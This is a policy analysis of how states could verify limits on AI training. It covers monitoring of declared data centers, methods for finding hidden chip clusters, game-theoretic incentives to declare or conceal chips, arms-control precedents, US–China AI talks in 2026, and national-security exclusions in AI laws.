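The demonstration would translate well to a data center. Operators could run a known training job with the power readings visible, hide the readings during the secret work, and then run another known job chosen by the inspectors. A barrier would turn the readings into a single answer, training or not training. Unlike plutonium in a sealed container, a data center's work can change within minutes, so the barrier would have to run all the time. If it reported every few seconds, it would produce a log of the site's activity, whereas one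 answer a week would reveal much less.

### Ready and unready checks

| Check | What other states would learn | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, sealing racks and watching the gates | The number of chips | Inspectors use similar methods at nuclear and missile sites |
| Confirming that chips are off | That the site is idle | Possible now |
| Power sensors behind an information barrier | Whether chips seem to be training | Laboratory tests of the sensors on single chips, but no barrier |
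| Traffic fingerprints | The amount of traffic | A design and a partial simulation |
| Repeating sampled jobs in a sealed room | Whether the sampled records are true | Exact repetition of inference on Nvidia chips, but no room |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a calculation is correct, and the model's design | Works on modest models, slowly |

At a classified site today, inspectors could count the chips and prevent their removal, but they could not reliably tell what the chips were computing unless the owner showed them. A cap on training at 10^27 FLOP could still work for a few years if a state's unchecked chips totaled less than about 16,000 H100-equivalents. Under a halt at 10^24 FLOP, the owner would have to switch the chips off or give inspectors much fuller access than Article VII, paragraph 5 suggests.

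*A system overview* sets a target of weeks or months for installing its equipment, using parts already on the market. That schedule does not include the time two rival governments would need to test each other's devices. States could start that testing before they had agreed on any limit, using a single server that holds no secrets.

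## Finding clusters that were not declared

Inspectors can count chips, seal racks and rerun jobs only at sites they know about. If an army left a cluster off the register, other governments would have to look for it themselves, and their chances of finding it would depend mainly on its size.

Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of locating chips, once for a government searching its own territory and once for foreign governments checking that it did so honestly. The table gives their ratings of eight of these methods for foreign governments. "Strong" means very useful, "partial" means useful but not dependable, and a dash means the method does not help for clusters of that size.

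| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Strong | Partial | — | — |
| Monitoring electricity use | Strong | Strong | — | — | — |
| Sales and supply records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| On-site inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Smuggling investigations | — | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
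| Whistleblowers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Location software on the chips | — | — | — | Partial | Partial |

These estimates are judgments, not test results. Satellites and power monitoring can flag a building that nobody suspected if it holds more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Finding smaller clusters depends on records and information from people. Inspections are judged effective for clusters as small as 100 chips, but inspectors must first know which site to visit.

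### Looking for buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to spot sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents by their cooling equipment. Such a site would occupy a building of about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In American data they cite, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings.

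Their figure of 10,000 is based largely on one public test. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. In its sample, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Recognizing data centers in a sample is easier than searching a country, where many factories and warehouses can look similar. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a country's 500,000 large buildings, for example, analysts would have 500 false leads to check.

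The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, concludes that ordinary satellite photographs work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding data centers from scratch. Even very large ones may look too generic to recognize, and photographs cannot show the chips inside.

In April 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Monitors could use dated images in the same way to check a government's account of a military construction project.

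The other case is Colossus, the data center that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The analyst identified three electrical substations there. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one of them, and another was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that its capacity was similar. The utility's later announcements were broadly consistent with this estimate.

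Estimates from cooling equipment were much rougher. Epoch AI's method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for the site's power, compared with a published figure of 300. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the two ends of that range differ by 300,000 chips. Photographs therefore cannot confirm the number of chips at a large declared site, so inspectors would have to count them inside.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites. In 2025, a flight over Memphis photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, although the authorities had offered the company permits for only 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extras. The flight was possible partly because the airspace was open, but a government could refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over a military base.

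Thermal images may help find clusters that photographs miss. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images that show details as small as 3.5 meters, and the analyst suggests testing such images on working data centers.

Electricity use is another clue. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which satellites can see. Aluminum smelters and desalination plants need similar lines, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to confirm it still makes aluminum. Electricity companies' records would narrow the list of sites to check, but a foreign government can get them only if the suspected state cooperates.

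The number of candidate sites rises quickly as clusters shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. The estimate probably leaves out some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use, and it predates much of the recent building boom. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 in the United States.

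Investigators could visit every site on a list of that length. But Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a data center of that size.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes underwater sites as a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, but it does not dismiss the risk entirely.

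### Counting the world's chips

Governments could also estimate how many chips factories have made, subtract those with known owners and locations, and investigate the rest. Epoch AI has published the best-known estimate of this kind, although it intended the work for research, not treaty enforcement.

The figure cited earlier, 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips traced to an owning company, comes from Koopmanschap and Barten. It agrees with Epoch's own pages:

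- Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about 14.3 million of 20.2 million.
- Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the cloud company CoreWeave 852,000 H100-equivalents and xAI about 550,000.
- Together they hold about 15.7 million.

The 20.2 million total counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents are only about 520,000 GPUs. A percentage of the 20.2 million is therefore a share of computing power.

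The word "traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did. Nvidia tells its investors roughly what share of its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and financial analysts estimate how that share divides among them. Epoch combined these figures with its model of Nvidia's total sales to estimate how many chips each company has. For Microsoft, it used 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Nobody followed individual chips from a factory to a building, and the estimates do not show which country the chips are in.

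Epoch AI assigns about 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents to China and 3.36 million to other owners, many of them ordinary organizations. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, research organizations such as the US national laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support but companies mostly own. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training AI. The Chinese category covers only chips that China-based companies bought through official channels.

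Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they use as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents could perform 5 × 10^26 operations in under six days. The largest known training runs were that size when the MIRI draft appeared.

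Finding a small military cluster this way would require much better data. In the earlier calculations, a state could keep about 32,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents under a notice agreement, or 0.16 percent of the world's stock. Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave, which publishes unusually detailed figures, ranges from 811,000 to 866,000, a spread of 55,000. Its estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

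Governments could make a better count than Epoch because they can demand serial numbers and sales records from chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors. They would also need to keep the count current. Epoch's figures end in 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as in 2024.

### Following smuggled chips

A hidden cluster in a country under export controls would most likely use chips that left the official supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power.

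Investigators usually find smuggling by comparing two records that should agree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the difference is the price of roughly 100,000 chips. Such a mismatch can have innocent causes, so Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

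Comparing the chips a company ordered with the chips in its data centers gives more specific evidence. According to one allegation, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. American prosecutors have also accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of illegally shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China.

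These cases show that chips are missing from one place, but not where they went. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips that Nvidia counts as sales to its largest customers went to mainland China instead, and thinks most smuggled chips pass through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The smuggled chips are therefore probably among the 3.36 million that Epoch assigns to other owners, and at the median estimate they would make up about a fifth of that total. A commercial data center, a university or the army in China could be using them.

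### Why a state's own cluster is harder to find

A smuggler or private company with an undeclared cluster has to hide it from the local police, who can search buildings, demand electricity bills, question technicians and pose as buyers of illegal chips. Scher and colleagues rate sting operations of this last kind as strong for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips within a country, but of no use to foreign governments, which cannot run them on another state's territory without a serious dispute over sovereignty.

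If the state owns the hidden cluster, its police will not look for it. The government also controls the airspace, the utility records and often the factories, and it can punish officials who talk. Location software on the chips could help find clusters hidden by private owners, but Scher and colleagues do not expect it to withstand a determined government. Foreign governments would have to rely on satellites, intelligence, foreign companies' sales records and informants. Strict security around the site would not be much of a clue, because military bases always have it.

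Informants may be the best way to find small military clusters. Even a secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, and some of them may think the work is dangerous. The MIRI draft would cancel secrecy contracts that prevent people from reporting violations, forbid governments from punishing those who do, and require states to offer them and their families asylum.

A cheating government is unlikely to protect people who expose it, so asylum abroad is the protection most likely to work. Scher and colleagues cite American precedents. A 1949 law lets the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their families, for national security or intelligence reasons, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

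Governments could also watch for missing researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are probably critical to building the most advanced models. If dozens of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, other governments might notice. A military that only adapted existing models would need fewer specialists, so it would be harder to notice.

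### When a country makes its own chips

Scher and colleagues rate supply records as a strong way to find clusters of every size, partly because even classified programs have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. The PLA's published purchase notices support this claim for foreign chips. The argument is weaker when the chip designer, the factory and the buyer are all in one country, because that country's government controls the records.

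China is moving in that direction. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia during the previous year as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Epoch's median estimate is that Chinese customers have officially bought 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips since 2022. That leaves about 700,000 of China's 1.12 million, presumably mostly from Huawei. If outsiders underestimated that remainder by 5 percent, they would miss 35,000 H100-equivalents, more than a notice agreement could tolerate.

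China would have a similar problem with the United States. American companies design most AI chips, so China would have to rely on their records, or on the US government's word, to learn what the US military had bought.

Monitors in chip factories could count new chips, but they would arrive too late to count those already made. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. So if monitors covered every known factory, a state could not easily add to a hidden stock, and other governments would mainly have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began.

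### How large a cluster could go unnoticed

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. If a government is actively hiding clusters, they cannot rule out undetected ones of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They caution that this is uncertain because intelligence agencies may have better methods than public research describes.

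The tolerances worked out earlier for two looser agreements were 16,000 H100-equivalents for a cap on training at 10^27 FLOP and 32,000 for a notice agreement. Both fall within that uncertain range, and both would shrink if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. The notice agreement's tolerance would fall to about 10,700 after one year and 3,600 after two, which is below the size that satellites can reliably find. A halt at 10^24 FLOP allows only 16 H100-equivalents, so it would depend on records and informants from the start.

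Several weak methods can add up to a good chance of detection. Suppose satellites had a 50 percent chance of revealing a cluster, sales records 40 percent and informants 30 percent. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance of finding the cluster would be 79 percent. That might deter a government with a lot to lose. The real chance would be lower if one precaution by the owner weakened several methods at once.

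### From suspicion to inspection

Evidence gathered from outside a building will rarely prove that it contains chips, so someone has to look inside. The MIRI draft allows any member with credible information about a suspected site to ask for a challenge inspection. Scher and colleagues modeled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no state appears to have used that treaty's challenge inspections.

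Once the agreement's executive council approved an inspection, the inspected state would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. During that time, other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the requesting state and the inspected state would have to accept the inspectors, who could pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

These inspectors would have an easier task than those at a declared secret site, because any undeclared cluster above the size threshold would break the agreement, whatever its chips were computing. Racks, power equipment and cooling make a large data center obvious to anyone inside. A military could cover its other equipment as long as inspectors could see that no racks were behind the covers. Two or three servers on a large base would be much easier to miss, and Scher and colleagues rate inspections as only partly useful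 for clusters of 16 chips.

The rule for approving inspections is the main weakness. The executive council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases, the sites the other would most want to see. By contrast, an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

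A limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country also makes undeclared clusters harder to find. If intelligence narrowed the search to 100 similar buildings, one of which held the cluster, 20 visits would have a one-in-five chance of finding it that year. The limit protects states from harassment. The council could raise it, but again only by consensus.

Inspections might also come too late to prevent a training run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, while a government that used the draft's complaint procedure first might wait five days for an explanation. Inspectors could still find the chips and stop the next run, but by then engineers could have copied the finished model elsewhere.

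A state might refuse to let inspectors in. In the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency used other governments' intelligence to demand a special inspection in North Korea, which it suspected of producing undeclared plutonium. The agency was right, but North Korea refused, and the agency could not force it to open the site. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

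## Reasons to declare and reasons to conceal

North Korea shut inspectors out while it was hiding plutonium. A state with nothing forbidden on the site may also refuse an inspection, because inspections can harm states that obey the rules. Faced with a proposed agreement to register AI chips, a defense ministry or intelligence agency could declare its clusters, urge its government not to join, or hide some clusters after the government had signed. Its choice would depend on what it gained by declaring, what the declaration exposed, and how likely other states were to find a hidden cluster.

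### What a declaration would buy

A state's main reason to declare its chips would be to get its rival's declaration in return. A defense ministry that knows little about a rival's computers tends to assume the worst and buy accordingly. The Pentagon wants $29.5 billion in one year for its AI arsenal, so if a verified count of Chinese military chips led Congress to spend a quarter less, the United States would save about $7 billion. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) makes a similar argument about arms in general: two rivals that both refrain from arming can reach the same outcome without the cost. The two sides would have to exchange their lists at the same moment, because a state that already had its rival's list would have less reason to hand over its own.

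An agreement could also cut violators off from new chips. That would worry the United States, whose companies design most chips, less than it would worry countries that import them. It might not worry China much either, because the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under license is the H200, and Reuters reported Bessent as saying that few Chinese buyers were ordering even that. An offer of better chips might appeal to China, but the United States tightened its limits in November.

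A state caught hiding a cluster could face sanctions, lose access to its rival's reports and restart the race it had joined the agreement to avoid. Under the MIRI draft, other states might also disable its data centers. These penalties might not deter a government that expected hidden chips to produce a decisive AI system within weeks, because it might think it would be beyond punishment by the time anyone found the chips.

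### What a declaration would cost

A government that expects an AI system to give it a lasting lead has the strongest reason to conceal its chips, since no reward for declaring them is likely to match that lead. Governments with smaller ambitions also have reasons to conceal chips.

One reason to conceal chips is the risk of espionage. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq after the Gulf War and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Strict rules for inspectors would reduce this risk, but a ministry would still remember what happened in Iraq.

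Inspectors can also expose weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the French might have stopped believing the promise if they had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". An army that buys AI chips sixteen at a time might also worry that inspections would reveal how few it has.

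Some secrecy protects officials more than the country. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting missile inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The leaders then accepted the inspections in the INF Treaty.

### Declared sites as targets

A ministry might also fear that an enemy could use a register to find targets. Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf in 2026 are the best evidence on this. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region went offline. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

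Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain strike was deliberate and meant to reveal the role such data centers played in enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Amazon said a drone had landed near the Bahrain site (Fortune 2026). On March 31, Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared 18 companies, most of them American, "legitimate targets", according to Asia Society. The Guard claimed further strikes on Oracle and Amazon sites in April, but IntelliNews could not verify them. In July, the Guard said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain. Officials and Amazon had not responded when Kamiar (2026) reported the claim in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*.

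These attacks show that states will bomb data centers in wartime. They are weaker evidence that declaring a site makes it a target, because Iran had no register to consult. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defense institute RUSI, judges it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites handled American or Israeli military work. Cloud companies do not publish their clients or where they run each job, but that secrecy did not protect the buildings.

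Registering a site with 100,000 chips would therefore add little danger, because satellites can find it anyway. The ministry's fear makes more sense for a cluster of a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, because the register might be the enemy's only source for its address. Keeping the register confidential would help against countries outside the agreement, but not against a rival that had signed it.

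To get lighter inspection at its sensitive sites, a state would have to identify them. According to RUSI, a data center that a military owns or runs is a lawful target in war, while a purely civilian one is protected. A list of sensitive sites would help an enemy tell military data centers from civilian ones, though it might also make the unlisted sites safer.

A data center is also easier to disable by bombing than its size suggests. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, says that destroying some of the chillers can take one fully offline. Dispersal is one defense, and according to Balents, the Pentagon's next cloud contract is meant to spread AI computing beyond a few fixed sites. A rule that gathered military chips into a limited number of declared buildings would do the opposite.

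### A worked example

Under the rule from cryptography described earlier, a government benefits on balance from concealing chips when *G* > *p* × *L*, where *G* is the expected gain, *p* the chance of detection and *L* the loss if caught. The break-even chance of detection is therefore *G*/*L*, and monitoring has to exceed it to deter the government.

The gain here is a chance of a lasting lead plus the value of the secrets that a declaration would have exposed. The numbers in the table are invented and only show how the answer changes. A lasting lead is worth 1,000 units. If the laggard is caught, it loses 80 units from no longer seeing the leader's declaration, 50 from losing access to chips and 70 from a renewed race. If the leader is caught, it loses 30 from no longer seeing the laggard's declaration and 70 from the race, but nothing in chips because it makes its own.

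| Government | Chance that hidden chips bring a lasting lead | Expected gain from the lead | Value of secrets kept | Total gain, *G* | Loss if caught, *L* | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard | 1% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Leader that doubts its lead will last | 2% | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Leader that expects its lead to last | 10% | 100 | 20 | 120 | 100 | Above 100% |

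The 79 percent chance of detection in the previous section's example would deter the laggard and the doubtful leader from concealing a cluster. At 30 percent, only the laggard would declare. The confident leader would conceal its cluster even if others were certain to find it.

The laggard could change its mind if it saw a secret project as its best hope of overtaking. At a 5 percent chance of a lasting lead, its total gain would be 60 and its break-even chance 30 percent. A laggard with its own chip industry would also fear the penalty less, but removing the 50 units for lost chips would raise its break-even chance only from 10 to 13 percent. The result depends much more on how likely a government thinks a lasting lead is, which is a guess about technology that inspectors cannot influence.

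Rivals could still win over the confident leader by offering concessions, such as better trade terms, that it would lose if caught cheating. If the chance of detection were 79 percent, concessions worth about 52 units would be enough. At 30 percent, they would have to be worth 300, because a cheating leader would usually escape detection and keep them.

A defense ministry may also count losses differently from the country as a whole. A renewed race that costs taxpayers 70 units might enlarge the ministry's budget, and lost chips would be the trade ministry's concern. If the laggard's defense ministry counted only 50 of the 200 units lost, it would break even on concealment at a 40 percent chance of detection instead of 10 percent. At a 30 percent chance, it would want to conceal even though the country would be better off declaring. The head of government would have to overrule it, as the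 Soviet leadership overruled its military over the INF Treaty.

### Why more monitoring can make agreement harder

The example treats the value of secrets as fixed, but closer monitoring exposes more of them. Coe and Vaynman built a formal theory of this conflict, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. One state may arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the discount on future rewards, the watched state keeps its word without inspections if:

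[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *W* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for complying. *W* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than after punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying. If λ is 10 percent, *S* is 100, *W* is 600 and *k* is 10, then τ must be at least 44 percent. If *W* is 900 instead, τ must be at least 78 percent.

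An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to offset the temptation to cheat. But too much monitoring would reveal so much secret information that the watching state would rather attack or outbuild its rival than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring avoids both problems, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a cheat would do no better than if there had been no deal, and a deal that held would save both sides the cost of arming. The War on the Rocks article is more pessimistic about a leader who expects a durable monopoly on AI. The two views are compatible if they differ only over concessions. Coe and Vaynman assume that the watching state can always offer a better settlement of other disputes, but it is hard to imagine what would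 compensate a government for giving up permanent supremacy, or why it would trust a promise to keep making concessions.

The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly strong. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspectors. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty became possible when negotiators narrowed the inspections.

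Coe and Vaynman say their cases include almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of those arms races, and does not prove that the trade-off caused each failure. Officials may also cite espionage when they have other reasons to refuse, and Soviet leaders suspected their own generals of doing this.

For AI, the theory predicts that states will accept monitoring of commercial data centers long before they accept it at classified ones, which also hold other secrets. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that stricter terms might have prevented a deal. The precedent is weaker for chips because a military base could not build a bomb without nuclear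 material from monitored plants, whereas a base that already has enough chips can train a model without anything from a monitored site.

War on the Rocks adds that better technology does not necessarily ease the trade-off. AI that helps analysts spot a forbidden training run would also help them learn other things from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Rivals could store the data and analyze it later with better AI, so a ministry would have to guess what today's reports could eventually reveal.

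The worked example shows how closer monitoring could backfire. Suppose light monitoring gives a 30 percent chance of detection and exposes 10 units' worth of the laggard's secrets, and the laggard declares. Closer monitoring doubles the chance to 60 percent but exposes 120 units' worth. The laggard's gain from concealment rises to 130, so it would declare only if the chance of detection were above 65 percent. At 60 percent, it prefers to hide the cluster.

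A War on the Rocks article proposes that monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and let the inspected state check what they collect, keep and pass on. The sensor that distinguished permitted Soviet missiles from banned ones did something like this. The article concedes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this for a large AI cluster against a determined government.

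Governments would have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismology could not determine either number, so both were political judgments. The talks did not produce a complete ban.

### Concealment and disclosure in practice

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and vaccine institutes. The convention had no inspectors. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the program's scale only after the head of one of its institutes defected in 1989, and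 President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The break-even rule explains most of this, because the chance of detection was low and the penalty was small even after exposure. Russia let American and British experts visit some civilian institutes but never opened its military biological sites. Fear of the United States also mattered. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had given up their own program.

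Biological weapons work was also easy to hide. War on the Rocks cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Their paper *Dual Use Deception* (2023) studies how such civilian uses affect the prospects for arms control. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but its computations are as hard to see as a fermenter's contents.

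Iraq's government, too, could reasonably expect to escape detection. It hid the extent of its nuclear program from inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War. It went on concealing most of its biological program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel and exposed what satellites and inspectors had missed.

The years after 1996 fit the trade-off better than the break-even rule. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by then, yet it still blocked inspectors from presidential palaces and from the security office that protected Saddam. He feared, with reason, that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. So even an enormous penalty may not persuade a government to admit inspectors if admitting them looks more dangerous. If an army refused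 to show its data center, other governments would likewise struggle to tell whether it was hiding a violation or protecting other secrets.

The data exchanges under START worked much better. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1991, they declared 10,563 and 10,271 warheads under its counting rules. Satellites could already detect most of the silos, bombers and submarines, so neither side could expect to hide many or lost much by reporting them. With a limit of 6,000 warheads, 60 hidden ones would have been a 1 percent violation. Coe and Vaynman argue that, generally, a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred. A halt on AI training that tolerates only 16 unmonitored chips is much closer to a limit of zero than START was.

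States can also stop making reciprocal declarations. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, START's successor, and stopped sharing data. President Vladimir Putin accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and called it absurd to let Americans inspect them. The treaty's terms had not changed, but worsening relations with the United States had made the trade-off less favorable to Russia.

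The United States has also disclosed the size of its nuclear stockpile without a treaty requiring it. In May 2010, it announced that it had 5,113 warheads at the end of September 2009. The disclosure carried little risk, because a total reveals no locations or designs and outside analysts had already estimated about 5,100. Britain published a ceiling for its stockpile the same month, but Russia and China did not follow. The United States withheld its updated figure in 2019 and resumed publication in 2021.

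A defense ministry could copy this by publishing its total AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, without listing any sites. Keeping the locations secret would protect small clusters from an enemy's missiles. However, outsiders could not verify the total, and the American example suggests that one country's disclosure would not by itself lead a rival to disclose.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

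Public statements from the US and Chinese governments up to early December 2026 deal with AI risks and incidents, not chip inventories. The first round of their current AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the round as candid, in-depth and constructive.

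After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own text, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both gave the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Both governments also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions chips, data centers or the armed forces.

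On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. UDN reported that the two governments had set the next round of talks for November 27.

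Exchanges like these are easy to accept because each side chooses what to reveal. A government that reports an accident doesn't have to say how many chips it owns. The incident channel could still help establish what a register would need, such as an agreed format and officials who can be reached, but neither side would learn much from it about the other's military computing.

American officials reason much like the leader in the worked example. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Neither has said whether he expects the lead to be permanent. A belief that it is permanent would do the most to rule out a declaration.

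China has revealed less publicly about its position. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The agreement on military decisions that Bessent described went further, but counting chips would not verify it, because the same server can run a model that recommends a strike and one that launches it.

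Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thinks both sides may prefer to start with something easy, and he considers farm trade much easier than AI or chip controls.

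## National-security exclusions in AI laws

No government has yet negotiated over the AI chips that its armed forces hold. But many governments have written AI rules, and several have left military AI out. They draw the line in different ways:

- An owner-based exclusion exempts whatever a defense ministry or intelligence agency holds.
- A purpose-based exclusion exempts whatever someone builds or uses for a certain end, as the November export rule does for commercial recommender systems. A private company can benefit from it too.
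- An activity-based exclusion depends on the act. A law may cover only the sale of a product, for example, or leave out research, whoever does it.

If a company trained a language model on 10,000 H100s in its own data center and sold it to banks and its country's defense ministry, an owner-based exclusion would not exempt the company, because the ministry owns neither the chips nor the model. Under the other two kinds of exclusion, the result would depend on how the law treats mixed purposes and whether it covers training at all.

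### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one of the most detailed exclusions. Article 2 exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organization is involved. It also exempts systems that stay outside the EU but produce results for purely military use inside it, such as an American program that analyzes satellite images for a European army.

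The EU AI Act's national-security exclusion depends on the purpose of an AI system. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a private firm that identifies people by face or gait for an intelligence agency, which falls outside the Act. If a company offers the same system to both police and intelligence agencies, it has to comply with the Act.

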